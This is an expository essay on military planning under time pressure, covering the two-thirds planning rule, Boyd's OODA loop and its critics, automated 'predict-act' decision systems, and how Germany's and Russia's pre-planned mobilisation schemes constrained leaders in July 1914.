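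In this case, haste strengthens the commander, who holds formal authority, because the staff has no list of options to control. The commander makes the main choice within the decision window, and the staff turns it into orders. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Military Planning* recommends roughly this division of work even when time is not short.

All this depends on the commander personally naming the course of action. If the operations officer proposes it and the commander only approves it, the shortened process leaves the commander worse off than the full one would, with no rejected alternative to compare the proposal with. Pitts notes that commanders are the most experienced people in their units but are often absent from planning. They may also be new to the kind of terrain or mission they face.

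Planning only one course of action also leaves fewer chances to notice an error. When Pitts commanded a tank company at Hohenfels, the battalion's operations officer showed him on the map where his tanks were to fire on the objective from. Pitts pointed out that a large hill stood between the position and the objective. He caught the mistake because he was in the room and had looked at the map. An officer who received the same instruction by radio an hour before the attack might not have discovered the hill until he arrived.

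Testing is the step most easily cut. Staff officers test a plan in a wargame, talking through it move by move while someone plays the enemy. From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022) lists testing against several enemy options among the things staffs often cut when time is short. Pitts has seen tired staffs hold the wargame anyway, late at night. Before long each specialist in turn answers "no change," and the plan formally passes with little real testing.

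He traces several failures in later fighting to such nights. In one, a battalion's mortars ran low on ammunition, and the resupply that the staff had planned did not move forward because nobody had set a trigger for it. A **trigger** is the observable condition that activates a prepared plan or a delegated authority, in this case perhaps a certain number of rounds left. From the Green Notebook recommends agreeing on triggers during planning so that the commander has fewer decisions to make under fire. For the mortars, the staff would already have decided how low ammunition could run before resupply moved forward.

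The U.S. Marine Corps designed its **rapid response planning process** to let a unit launch a mission within six hours of receiving the order. Marine expeditionary units, forces of roughly 2,200 people aboard ships, use it for tasks such as evacuating an embassy or recovering the crew of a crashed aircraft. The steps resemble those of ordinary planning, but the unit saves time by preparing before it sails. It lists the missions it is likely to receive, assigns troops and a leader to each, rehearses them and fixes the format of every briefing.

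When an order comes, the commander and a small group of senior officers agree on a course of action. The people who will carry it out then do the detailed planning while their troops collect equipment, and everyone meets for a final briefing before launch. A third of six hours is two hours, so the senior group has little time to devise a new plan. The commander decides whether the mission resembles one the unit has rehearsed and, if so, what to change. If it doesn't, the preparation helps much less, though fixed briefings and practised teamwork still save some time.

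### Three hours for Captain Decker

Perez gives the example of Captain Decker, who commands B Company, a mechanised infantry company with three platoons. His battalion has seen enemy troops crossing the boundary with a neighbouring unit, and orders him to carry out a movement to contact, an advance to find an enemy whose exact position is unknown. The company has to start in three hours, so Decker keeps one hour for himself and divides it into four parts.

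In the first five minutes Decker confirms the order with the battalion and radios a warning order to his company. He gives the task and the two lines on the map between which the company will advance, and mentions one enemy platoon in the area. He also says he expects to put the first and second platoons in front and the third behind. He tells crews to start rehearsing and leaders to meet him in 25 minutes.

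For the next 25 minutes Decker studies the map and the enemy and makes a tentative plan. Perez recommends turning the map upside down to see the ground from the enemy's side. A small drone might help, but Decker has to judge whether it is worth the time it takes to launch. At minute 30 the leaders arrive with the pieces the company's procedures require of them, and they complete the plan together in 20 minutes. Decker spends the last ten minutes hearing whether anything has changed, issuing the order and having the leaders repeat it back.

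Decker can be so brief because most of the order, which would otherwise fill pages, already exists in the company's written and rehearsed "plays." These are a form of **standing operating procedure**, a rehearsed routine that a unit carries out on a short command. The company has two plays for a movement to contact. When Decker names one, each platoon knows its place in the formation and which rehearsals to hold.

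Who, then, wrote the plan?

| Part of the plan | Who settled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Where to advance, and when to start | The battalion | In its order to Decker |
| The two possible formations and their rehearsals | Whoever wrote the company's procedures | In training |
| Which formation, and which platoons lead | Decker | In the first five minutes |
| What the enemy may do | Decker, with the platoon leaders | Minutes 5 to 50 |
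| Supply and the evacuation of casualties | The second-in-command and the senior sergeant | Minutes 5 to 50 |
| Artillery and mortar targets | The artillery adviser | Minutes 5 to 50 |
| Control lines on the map, and the final order | Decker | Minutes 30 to 60 |

Decker passes the counterfactual test on the formation, the choice that matters most to his platoons. Had he preferred the other play, he could have named it at minute 5 and the company would have rehearsed it instead. He would fail the test on a third formation that nobody had practised. He could still order it, but he would have to explain it at length over the radio and give up the unsupervised rehearsals, on which his timetable mostly depends.

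If Decker took over last month, his predecessor chose the two formations for him. But the plays specify less than a war plan does, because they set how the platoons move in relation to one another and not which valley they move through. That makes them closer to training than to a plan for a particular bridge, and Decker still decides almost everything that depends on the ground.

Even Decker's own choice soon becomes hard to change. In the warning order he says that he "anticipates" the formation, which leaves him room to change his mind. Suppose that at minute 30 a platoon leader shows him that the enemy could strike from the flank, and that the other play would be safer. The crews have rehearsed the wrong play for only 25 minutes and have two and a half hours left, so they can still switch easily. If he switched at minute 150, the company would start the advance in a formation it had hardly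 practised for this mission. He therefore settles more of the plan in the first five minutes, when he knows least, than in any later five.

In the example, the commander's hour also takes up most of the platoon leaders' time. The platoons still get two full hours after the final order, the two thirds that the rule requires. But during the first hour, the platoon leaders spend up to 55 minutes working for the company, studying the enemy for Decker and then attending his meeting, while their sergeants run the rehearsals. Decker gets better information than he could have gathered alone, but the platoon leaders reach minute 60 with little done on their own plans.

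Perez invented Captain Decker to illustrate a method, so the example isn't evidence that real companies manage it. In it, nobody reports late, misunderstands the radio or marks a line wrongly on a map. Perez says that Army courses rarely train lieutenants and sergeants to plan under such pressure. The short planning periods in those courses last four to eight hours, while a real change of orders may allow only one or two. The leaders may also be short of sleep.

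### How far up stored procedures reach

Plays work best in small units. According to Pitts, nearly everything a platoon does between its assembly area and its objective is a drill, and its leader mainly decides which drills to use, where and in what order. A company commander puts the platoons' drills into a sequence. Drills can't cover a battalion's work, which is to fit companies together on a particular piece of ground, with artillery, engineers and supply arriving at the right moments.

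The level of command helps to explain an apparent disagreement about unfinished orders. Hilliard and his co-authors, whose examples mostly come from companies, criticise company commanders who hold back an order until it is complete. They want commanders to publish what they have within their third of the time and send short amendments as answers come in. Pitts, whose examples mostly come from battalions, criticises orders that go out with essential parts missing. A platoon with good drills can safely fill the gaps in a company order, but when four companies separately fill the gaps in a battalion order, two of them may choose the same street.

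In another chapter of the Center for Army Lessons Learned's 2016 collection, Lieutenant Colonel Rod Morgan reports that most units reach the National Training Center without usable written procedures for their command posts. Some have none. In others, the file is on a new officer's computer, or a sergeant has the only printed copy and it is ten years old. Following a ten-year-old document lets officers who left long ago make some of the unit's decisions. Without any document, the unit has to work out in the middle of a battle who answers the radio and who updates the map.

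### What the training centres report

American observers broadly agree that headquarters often break the rule. Pitts writes that the staffs he watched "consistently denied subordinate echelons their two-thirds of the time." They were slow because most had only just formed, were working through the planning process for the first or second time, and had no standard formats to start from.

Hilliard and his co-authors give a similar account from California. The battalion staffs that struggled most arrived with incomplete or untested procedures. They produced documents instead of plans, and repeated steps they had not finished properly the first time. As a result, a company commander might have only three hours to produce an order and still leave time for the platoons. Many of those commanders then also broke the rule by polishing the order. The U.S. Army published its handbook on the planning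 process partly to reverse such trends in its exercises.

The three captains write that units which follow the rule are "far more successful" at the National Training Center. Their judgement deserves some weight because they are experienced and have watched many units, but they do not say how many units they compared, how they knew which ones had followed the rule, or what they counted as success. Even if the pattern is real, the rule may not explain it. A well-trained staff finishes its order early and also writes a better one, so its battalion would probably do well even if the order came late.

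One of Pitts's cases suggests that lack of time is sometimes the smaller part of the problem. An airborne battalion had to seize an airfield, and its staff had written the order weeks before the exercise. They had planned the jump in detail, but the plan for what followed was only a route to the airfield and a circle drawn around it. During the fight the commander could not control his companies or say how much of the airfield they had cleared. Afterwards Pitts gave him and his staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used, and in 15 minutes they produced a much better one. Having already fought the battle helped them a great deal, but the weeks they had beforehand had not led to a good plan, and a larger share of the planning time would not have either.

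The only statistical study in the 2016 collection is about sleep. Over four training rotations, Captain Preston Robinson compared how much 187 company commanders slept with how well their companies did on the same ten measures. No company whose commander slept less than four hours a night scored above average on any measure. Robinson believes that rest makes commanders think better, and laboratory research supports him in general. But a commander with a capable second-in-command and a punctual battalion can both sleep more and fight better, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference was due to sleep. Robinson recommends a further study with wrist monitors.

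His numbers relate to planning time indirectly, because a company commander whose order arrives late has to take the missing hours from the platoons or from the night. Published studies that time the planning itself are hard to find. Researchers would have to record when each order reached each level of command, over enough exercises to compare units of similar skill, and then check whether the platoons that received more time performed better.

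## Tempo and the OODA loop

The best-known argument that a force should decide faster than it has to comes from John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and Air Force colonel. After retiring in 1975, he spent years giving briefings on how to win conflicts of every kind. He published almost nothing, and his slides passed from hand to hand until Air University Press printed them as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

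### Boyd's argument for speed

Boyd started from air combat. In the briefing "Patterns of Conflict" he asked for a fighter that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent while out-turning it, so that the pilot could choose when to fight. He then extended the idea to war in general, arguing that to win, a force should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's **OODA loop**, the cycle of observing (taking in information), orienting (making sense of it), deciding and acting.

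Boyd's reason was that a slower opponent cannot form an accurate picture of what is happening. Suppose a battalion changes position every two hours, and its enemy needs four hours to turn a report into an attack. At noon the enemy commander learns that the battalion is in a wood. The battalion moves at one o'clock and again at three, so the attack at four hits an empty wood. The commander asks for a new report and orders another attack for eight o'clock, but the battalion moves twice more before then.

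In this example the enemy stays two moves behind however long the fight lasts. For the confusion to grow, as Boyd expected, the enemy has to react to it by slowing down. After two attacks on empty ground, the enemy commander might stop trusting the scouts and spend two extra hours checking each report. Attacks would then arrive three moves late, giving the commander still more reason to check. Boyd described the aim as compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's until the adversary's organisation collapses into disorder, overreacting to some events and underreacting to others.

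Boyd's examples include the German attack on France in 1940 and the American F-86 fighter's contest with the MiG-15 in Korea. He chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often the faster side loses. Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, defends Boyd by citing the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that since 1900 the larger force has won only about 60 per cent of the time and the more technologically advanced force about half the time. If so, something other than size and technology decides many battles, but it may not be speed.

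### The four steps and the fuller diagram

Most people know the loop as four words in a circle. Richards drew it that way in a 1989 briefing for the aircraft maker Lockheed, according to *The OODA Loop and Lean*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas. Boyd first produced his own diagram in June 1995, in a short set of slides called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". The printed edition cut off part of the diagram, and Air University's *Errata* supplied a corrected version.

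In Boyd's diagram, observation takes in outside information, changing circumstances and the results of one's own actions. These feed into orientation, where people combine new information with their previous experience, culture and genetic inheritance. Two routes lead from there to action. One passes through a decision, which Boyd labels a hypothesis, with the action as its test. The other, "implicit guidance and control", runs from orientation to action without an explicit decision. Another arrow runs from orientation back to observation, because what people expect affects what they look for.

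A Second World War example shows the shorter route. American Corsair pilots knew that the Japanese Zero could not turn right effectively in a high-speed dive. According to Lenane's *The Long Slow OODA Loop*, a Corsair pilot with a Zero behind him in a dive turned right without comparing options, waited for the Zero to pass and swung in behind it.

Richards thinks most action against an opponent should happen this way. That makes it harder to say who decides, because there may be no moment of decision for anyone to control. The rule about turning right is almost as specific as a plan, and whoever discovered the Zero's weakness had settled much of what the pilot would do. The pilot still had to recognise the situation and judge when to turn.

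### Whether one side can be faster

Boyd's argument for deciding quickly holds only if a force can gain speed relative to its opponent, this advantage disorients the opponent, and the benefit exceeds the loss from thinking less.

Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, rejects the first premise, arguing that there is no cycle to speed up. In the Gulf War of 1991 and later operations, divisions reacted far faster than such a cycle would allow. A division seems to need at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, so its loop should take at least 36 hours. Storr concludes that observing, orienting and acting go on continuously, with an occasional decision, and that the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle is "deeply flawed".

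Richards replies that Storr has refuted a circular diagram that Boyd never drew. This is fair about the diagram, but Richards also reports that for about twenty years Boyd described the loop aloud as much the same circle. The slides of "Patterns of Conflict" also refer to a "time cycle". Storr was therefore criticizing an idea that Boyd had presented, even if Boyd later moved away from it.

A better reply is that Storr's own evidence allows for differences in speed. Divisions beat the 36 hours because their staffs plan the next operation during the current one, and because units change what they are doing without waiting for a new plan. Some forces do both better than others. Boyd also gave each level of command its own cycle, which is longer at levels with more events to consider, so a platoon can react several times within one divisional operation. Storr's objection counts against using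 a single cycle time for a whole division, but it doesn't refute the first premise.

### Whether speed confuses the opponent

Acting fast does little good at the wrong moment. Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that a force that simply decides as fast as it can loses touch with what its opponent is doing. He points out that NATO defines tempo as the rate or rhythm of activity relative to the adversary's, which covers timing as well as speed. He uses the example of a boxer, who is most vulnerable between landing a jab and throwing the next punch. A fighter can exploit that gap by moving slowly until the opponent has adapted and then accelerating, or by setting a quick pace, provoking the opponent into committing, and delivering the final blow late.

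Lenane passes on a story from a veteran of Guadalcanal, the Pacific island where American and Japanese forces fought for six months from August 1942. Late in the campaign, when the Japanese were starving, the Americans waited until the wind blew towards the enemy lines and then cooked breakfast. The smell drew the Japanese into a charge against machine guns the Americans had already set up. The story is one man's recollection, but it shows how a force can control when a fight happens by waiting.

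Boyd's defenders accept most of this. Boyd wanted a force to be quicker, but also less conspicuous and more irregular. Slightly East of New (2014) describes conflict as a game of "dueling orientations", in which each side tries to keep the more accurate model of the situation. According to Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, the side that controls the pace has the quicker loop even if the other side's loops are inherently faster.

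That last step protects the theory by making its second premise true by definition. If "quicker" means "in control of the pace", a slow force that wins the initiative counts as quick, so no slow winner can be a counterexample. Richards comes close to the same position when he writes that anyone who produces panic and collapse in an opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however one draws it. Read this way, the premise no longer gives a commander any reason to hurry. To test it, researchers would have to time both sides from report to action before checking which side became confused.

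A more useful defence puts adaptation ahead of speed. Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore who wrote his doctorate on Boyd, treats the race to get round the loop faster as a popularised interpretation of Boyd's idea. The political scientist Grant Hammond likewise writes that people have widely misread the loop as a way to win by speeding up, in his foreword to Brown and Osinga (2025), *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, a collection of Boyd's transcribed lectures. Boyd's slides largely support them. His stated strategic aim was to reduce the adversary's capacity to adapt while improving one's own, and he listed rapidity alongside variety, harmony and initiative.

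But some defenders go too far. An early slide in "Patterns of Conflict" recommends a faster tempo "in order to win", although Richards writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for the side that goes through the loop faster. Boyd seems to have valued speed because it makes adapting harder for the other side. If so, speed should matter less against an opponent who isn't trying to adapt, such as a garrison with orders to hold its bunkers whatever happens.

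### Whether speed is worth the loss of thought

A quick decision can be a bad one. The Strategy Bridge gives the example of General MacArthur, who hurried two American forces into North Korea in the autumn of 1950. The advance drew China into the war and led to a series of disastrous defeats. Ridgway took over one of the two forces, the Eighth Army, that December.

Whether haste pays depends on how fast the other side is changing the situation. Suppose a commander can decide in 10 minutes and be right 60 per cent of the time, or take 40 minutes and be right 80 per cent of the time. A correct decision still fails if the enemy changes the situation before the commander has finished. If such changes come at random, on average once every *T* minutes, a decision that takes *t* minutes and is right with probability *q* succeeds with probability

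**q × e^(−t/T)**

| Average time between enemy changes | Decide in 10 minutes | Decide in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 51% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 68% |

The hasty decision is better against the faster enemy, even though it is wrong two times in five, but the commander should take the full 40 minutes against the slower one. The two choices are equally good when the enemy changes the situation about every hour and three quarters.

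The formula ignores the damage a wrong decision can do, and it treats an outdated decision as worthless, which isn't always true. But it does show why the value of speed varies. It also suggests that a force should slow down after early success. If its quick moves have confused the enemy, so that *T* rises from one hour to four, the commander has more time to think and loses by continuing to rush.

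Deliberating longer can also make the whole job faster. Richards cites a 1995 study of car design which found that a company can shorten total design time by making sure it never has to revisit a decision. Parallel planning also risks having to redo work.

### Conflicts with more than two sides

Boyd uses the language of a duel, in which only the opponent's collapse matters. Richards accepts that this fits only some conflicts. He writes that where customers or voters decide the winner, tricks that would work in war may offend them and backfire.

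War between states is often closer to this than to a dogfight. In Korea, MacArthur's speed worked against him because of China, which was not yet fighting when his advance began. A shocked neutral may join the other side, and an ally may refuse to follow a decision it had no time to discuss. Confusing an opponent is also dangerous when the aim is a measured response. Boyd wanted adversaries to overreact as well as underreact. Overreaction is useful if it makes a general commit his reserves too soon, but far less useful if it makes a government mobilise its army.

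Boyd saw part of the problem. His grand strategy, which covers a nation's overall aims, includes attracting the uncommitted and ending wars on terms that do not lead to new ones. He admitted that these constructive goals seem to clash with the destructive methods he recommends for fighting, but argued that a quick victory with little destruction makes generous peace terms possible. His argument assumes that victory comes quickly and that outsiders stay out until it does.

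### Acting on intent and preparing responses

A force can gain speed in two ways that writers on tempo often conflate. A commander can tell subordinates what to achieve and let them choose how, or planners can work out responses in advance so that someone only has to start them.

The brigade commander might tell the officer at the bridge to keep enemy vehicles off the near bank until dark. If the enemy turns towards a ford a mile downstream, the officer can send men there without asking. Charges laid in advance are quicker to use at the bridge but don't help at the ford. Acting on intent gives the officer effective authority over the method, while the prepared demolition leaves that authority with the planners.

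Boyd favoured acting on intent, and he drew his model from the German army's mobile operations in the Second World War. He described a mission as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to leave the subordinate wide freedom in how to do so. Before accepting, the subordinate may object that the task is infeasible or the resources inadequate.

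Boyd wanted senior commanders to set aims, allocate resources and sketch flexible plans, while junior commanders took the sudden actions that opportunities call for. One reason was that higher levels take longer to decide, so a platoon that must ask permission moves at the pace of its division. The other was that fixed responses make a force predictable. His briefing "Organic Design for Command and Control" lists the "fixed recipe" among harmful ways of working, because it ties people to a formality and cuts them off from what is happening around them.

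The U.S. Marine Corps adopted much of this. Hammond, who also edited the slides, gives Boyd, along with General Al Gray and Colonel Mike Wyly, a large share of the credit for its doctrine of manoeuvre warfare. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes General Charles Krulak, later head of the Corps, as saying that Marines learned from Boyd about "compressing time, using time as an ally". The Corps's basic manual, *Warfighting* (1997), known as MCDP 1, calls for decentralised command, in which subordinates decide based on their senior's intent instead of passing information up and waiting for an answer. This helps the force keep up its tempo and cope with disorder. In practice the Corps also prepares responses, as its six-hour rapid response planning shows.

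Acting on intent also requires preparing people in advance. Boyd quotes the German general Günther Blumentritt, who said the system presupposed officers who had received exactly the same training over long years of peace. Boyd thought that without such a common outlook, superiors could not give subordinates freedom and still keep the overall effort coherent. He proposed putting people with different skills through a variety of situations together until they understood one another with few words. An army can write a contingency plan in a week, but it can't make up for years of neglecting this training on the eve of a battle.

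Intent is also a weak way to coordinate subordinates. Boyd concedes that a contract between one superior and one subordinate does nothing to harmonise the work of several subordinates. The British tank companies that Pitts watched had this trouble when they attacked separately and each lost. Boyd's remedy is the *Schwerpunkt*, a German term for the focus of main effort, meaning the one place or unit that everyone else supports. A subordinate who knows the focus can work out how to support it without further orders.

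Quick decisions at the front were not enough to win the Germans' 1918 campaign. Small assault groups slipped between Allied strongpoints and succeeded immediately up to battalion level, but the offensives failed at the level of corps and armies. Boyd blames General Ludendorff for sending reserves to where resistance had hardened instead of where the attack was succeeding. The assault troops were also exhausted, supplies could not keep up, and senior commanders' communications were too immobile for them to learn quickly where the advances were.

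A superior can stay informed without taking decisions back. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish visited his units and listened in on their radio networks. Once, by his own account, he corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle forming at a subordinate headquarters. By the counterfactual test, such a commander keeps authority over the purpose and can still stop a serious mistake, but deliberately hands the choice of method to a known person.

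Much of Boyd's evidence for the German system comes from German generals describing their own methods after the war. They had an interest in praising those methods, and their side lost. The reasons for decentralising are sound enough without the generals' accounts, but they don't establish how much of any victory decentralising explains.

### White's predict-act argument

Computers may be pushing armies towards prepared responses, whatever their doctrine recommends. Sam White, deputy director of the U.S. Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, makes this case in *Untying the OODA Loop*. White (2026) argues that the demand for speed is turning the loop into a straight line he calls "predict-act", in three stages:

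1. **Recognition replaces observing and orienting.** Software fuses the incoming data into one picture. The F-35 fighter, for instance, projects a combined radar and camera picture onto the pilot's visor.
2. **Anticipation replaces recognition.** The system maps out what may happen next. White's examples include software that uses terrain, supply routes and past movements to forecast where an enemy will set up defences days later.
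3. **Prediction absorbs the decision.** The system calculates a single best outcome and gives it a confidence score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system acts with no human decision in between.

In the last stage, the commander decides only the conditions under which the machine will act. This is a form of pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance for a subordinate or a machine to act if stated conditions hold. Here the confidence score triggers the action. White finds this already happening in automatic air defence and in Ukrainian drones that complete their attacks when jammed. He sees the same tendency in software that proposes courses of action with confidence levels.

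A commander who sets the threshold still decides something important. White recommends near-certainty in a murky crisis short of war, where a wrong action could start a conflict, and a lower threshold in fast defensive fighting, where survival depends on speed. Standard decision theory gives the reason. Let *F* be the harm from acting when the prediction is false, and *M* the harm from failing to act when it is true. If the score is an accurate probability, the machine should act only when it exceeds

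**F / (F + M)**

If a false alarm would do 99 times as much harm as a missed attack, the threshold should be 99 per cent. If a missed attack would be four times as bad as a false alarm, it should be only 20 per cent. The right number depends on a judgement about harm that the software cannot supply. A commander who makes this judgement passes the counterfactual test on the rule, though not on any single action taken under it. If the commander leaves the manufacturer's setting unchanged, somebody else has decided the rule as well.

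The scores may also be wrong. White warns that an enemy can feed false patterns into the sensors to provoke a predictable response, which would make the faster side the easier one to manipulate. Because the models are trained on past data, they cannot recognize events without precedent, and a creative adversary could exploit that. He also fears that two automated forces might trigger each other's responses before any leader notices, much as trading programs did in the stock-market crash of May 2010.

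His safeguards include filters that warn of deception, and defaults that make the machine hold back or take defensive measures when it is uncertain. He also wants special teams to attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses, and random audits in which staffs reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine-made plan. Such an audit can reveal that officers no longer understand what they are approving, but it takes place outside the decision window, so it can't stop an imminent action.

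Several readers responded that White had started from the wrong loop. In the longest reply below White's article, one reader objects that orientation is not the second of four steps, so software cannot merge it with the first. A fused picture on a visor improves observation, but pilots still have to make sense of it. If the system acts before they have, it has bypassed orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader adds that, besides matching patterns, experienced commanders notice when something expected is missing, imagine how a plan might fail and build a causal explanation of events, and that pattern-matching software may do none of this.

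White had partly anticipated the complaint. He writes that whether predict-act is the loop's evolution or its replacement is an academic question, because armies are fielding the systems either way. His warning about machines that act without understanding also holds under any version of the loop. But his article treats Boyd mainly as a theorist of completing the loop faster, so it gives less attention to who supplies the machine's orientation.

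The same reader corrects that point by noting that a confidence score depends on training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years before the fighting. Those people hold some of the authority that the commander appears to exercise by setting the threshold. The reader proposes deliberate pauses in which somebody asks whether a label is a fact or a probability, and which single piece of evidence would most change the assessment. The time for those pauses would have to come from the seconds that predict-act is meant to save.

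## Plans prepared in advance, and the test of July 1914

General staffs were preparing responses in advance long before they had software to help. A **pre-planned option** is a complete plan that planners write before an event and keep ready for someone to select. It fixes five things early, as Germany's plan for a European war shows:

| What the plan fixes | Germany, August 1914 |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Belgium would offer little resistance, Russia would mobilise slowly, and infantry could march up to 30 kilometres a day for weeks |
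| Forces | Most of the army in the west, a much smaller force in the east |
| Sequence | Seize Liège, cross Belgium, defeat France, then move the troops east |
| Trigger | The Kaiser's order to mobilise |
| Alternatives | No current plan for fighting Russia alone |

Historians usually call Germany's war plan the Schlieffen Plan, after the chief of staff who designed it. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke, a nephew of the Moltke who took over the Prussian staff in 1857, changed parts of it. StrategyPage's *A Critique of Planning for "The Day"* describes the number of assumptions as the plan's biggest problem. The timing was also a gamble. According to Mental Floss' *WWI Centennial*, Moltke told his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that he counted on finishing with France about six weeks after the fighting began. The General Staff had an alternative plan for deploying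 in the east, which it revised every year until 1913 and then dropped.

A **branch** is chosen while the force is already carrying out a plan, which distinguishes it from a pre-planned option. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* describes branches and sequels as planned alternatives or follow-on phases for likely contingencies. A brigade attacking a village might have a branch ready in case the enemy has blown the bridge. A pre-planned option specifies the place and the enemy, unlike a standing operating procedure such as Captain Decker's plays, so it goes out of date sooner, as old target records do.

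Plans also change over time. Hamilton, in *War Planning*, warns against assuming that leaders simply take out a finished plan and follow it. France went to war with Plan XVII and Russia with a modified version of Mobilisation Schedule 19A, and some leaders made major changes at the last minute. Because plans are revised over years, political leaders who take part have many chances to influence them before a crisis.

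### American contingency plans and deterrent options

The U.S. armed forces write **contingency plans** for crises they expect. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, a commercial handbook on official doctrine, explains that if an approved plan closely resembles the crisis that occurs, planners can refine or adapt it for the force to carry out. They always have to modify the plan to suit conditions at the time. The most detailed plans include a schedule of which units travel, in what order and through which ports, much like the railway timetables of 1914.

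According to NDU Press (2017), each major American command now bases its operations on a campaign plan, which continuously pursues American aims by means short of armed conflict. American doctrine calls a contingency plan a branch because it departs from this ongoing campaign. A contingency plan should include options to escalate, to de-escalate and to return to the campaign.

The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0) requires the major commands to offer several feasible options, state the risks, and assess how the campaign affects the assumptions in their contingency plans. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* notes that planners use much the same process in a crisis as beforehand, so in a crisis they mainly lack time.

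A **flexible deterrent option** is a limited action, prepared in advance, that a government can take early in a crisis to discourage an opponent from going further. It might recall an ambassador, freeze bank accounts, publish evidence of troop movements or send an aircraft carrier. The president can order one of these without starting the war plan, and so has an option between doing nothing and fighting. The opponent may mistake the action for the start of an attack, especially if it also makes the force readier to fight.

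### How a plan becomes hard to change

A leader with every right to reject a plan may still need it. If the staff has prepared only one plan, a leader who rejects it has none until the staff writes another. The leader can still refuse to act, but that may be the one option everyone in the room agrees is unacceptable.

Changing part of the plan can be as hard as replacing it, because the movements depend on one another. The Marine Corps illustrates this with an infantry attack supported by artillery. If the guns fire on a fixed schedule, a change in the infantry's timing forces a change in the schedule. The Corps calls this tight coupling. In most fighting it prefers loose coupling, in which the guns fire when called and the infantry can run late without disrupting the rest of the plan.

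Railways left the planners of 1914 less room for loose coupling. According to Barbara Tuchman, as quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), the German deployment used 11,000 trains running ten minutes apart. At that rate, a line carries 144 trains a day, so 11,000 trains would fill ten lines for more than a week. If one line closed for six hours, 36 trains would miss their slots, and some might be carrying the guns of a division whose infantry was travelling on another line.

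The Marine Corps observes that when resources are scarce, planners tend towards tightly integrated plans, which use them efficiently. Such plans take more expertise to write than looser ones, but less to carry out. A leader who wants to change one therefore depends on the planners who wrote it, since the officers running the trains may know only their own part.

Finally, changing course takes time, and a half-assembled army is vulnerable. At the end of July 1914, as Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, recounts, the French chief of staff, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day's delay in mobilising would cost 15 to 20 kilometres of territory. A leader should change plans only if

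**advantage of the new plan > harm per day of exposure × days needed to change**

If Joffre was right, France would lose 45 to 60 kilometres of territory during a three-day change of plan, before the better plan had gained anything. The change usually takes longer the further the first plan has proceeded. Estimates of both the days needed and the ground lost per day tend to come from the staff that wrote the existing plan.

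### Russia: from partial to general mobilisation

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum and declared war on 28 July. Russia supported Serbia and had an alliance with France, while Germany supported Austria-Hungary.

The Russian government took its first military decisions on 24 and 25 July, when it agreed on measures that would let the army mobilise faster later. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in the main essay of the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that Russia's leaders knew these measures might provoke Germany, because otherwise they would not have tried to keep them secret.

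On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then withdrew his approval that evening after a telegram from his cousin, Kaiser Wilhelm II. He instead ordered partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. This partial mobilisation was close to what planners would now call a deterrent option, since it threatened Austria-Hungary without directly threatening Germany.

The Russian general staff had a schedule for mobilising against Germany and Austria-Hungary together, but none for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. Its officers argued that an improvised partial mobilisation would disorganise the railways and leave Russia unable to mobilise fully if Germany joined in. On 30 July, as Van Evera (1984) recounts, the chief of staff, General Janushkevich, warned the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that Russia could lose the war "before we had time to unsheath our sword".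 The minister of agriculture told Sazonov that delay would lead to "certain catastrophe". Sazonov took the case for general mobilisation to the Tsar, who ordered it that day.

Nicholas passes the counterfactual test on whether to mobilise against Germany. He had stopped a general mobilisation the evening before and the army had obeyed, so he could have refused again. He comes close to failing the test on partial mobilisation, which he thought was the right response, because his staff told him it would put the country's defence at risk. The planners had removed that option years earlier by never preparing a plan for it, though they may not have meant to limit him. We can't know how much disruption partial mobilisation would have caused, and the officers who predicted disruption wanted general mobilisation.

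Russia's partial mobilisation had meanwhile begun to work as a threat. Trachtenberg points out that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought the Russians were bluffing until he learned of it on 29 July. At three o'clock the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated solution. Later on 30 July Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise, warning that every hour of delay added to Russia's head start. Germany's political and military leaders were pressing their ally in opposite directions. Russia's general mobilisation then strengthened Moltke's argument and weakened Bethmann's.

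### Berlin, 1 August

Most armies could mobilise and then wait at the frontier, but the German army had to attack almost at once because its route through Belgium depended on the fortress city of Liège and its railway junction. Moltke had written before the war that the advance would hardly be possible without Liège, and that the army could take it only by striking before the Belgians fortified the gaps between the forts. Van Evera gives this as one reason mobilisation meant war for Germany. A leader who ordered mobilisation had only a few days to change his mind.

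The Kaiser's order of 1 August consisted of one sentence and a date. In the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, it directs the army and navy to make ready for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and sets 2 August as the first day of mobilization. The Kaiser and the chancellor signed the order, but military staffs had worked out the details over the preceding years.

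A report then arrived from London that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. The report was wrong, but the Kaiser believed it and told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised". He said the arrangements had taken a year to complete and nobody could alter them. The Kaiser told him that his uncle would have given a different answer.

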